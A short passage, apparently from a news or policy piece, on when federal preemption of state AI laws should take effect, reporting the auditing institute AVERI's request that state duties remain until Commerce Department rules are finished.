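Much depends on when preemption takes effect. The auditing institute AVERI, which praised the July bill, asked its sponsors not to displace state laws until their federal replacements are ready. Under that arrangement, state duties would stay in force even if the Commerce Department took two years to write its rules or never finished them. Companies that wanted relief from state law would have a reason to press the department to finish.
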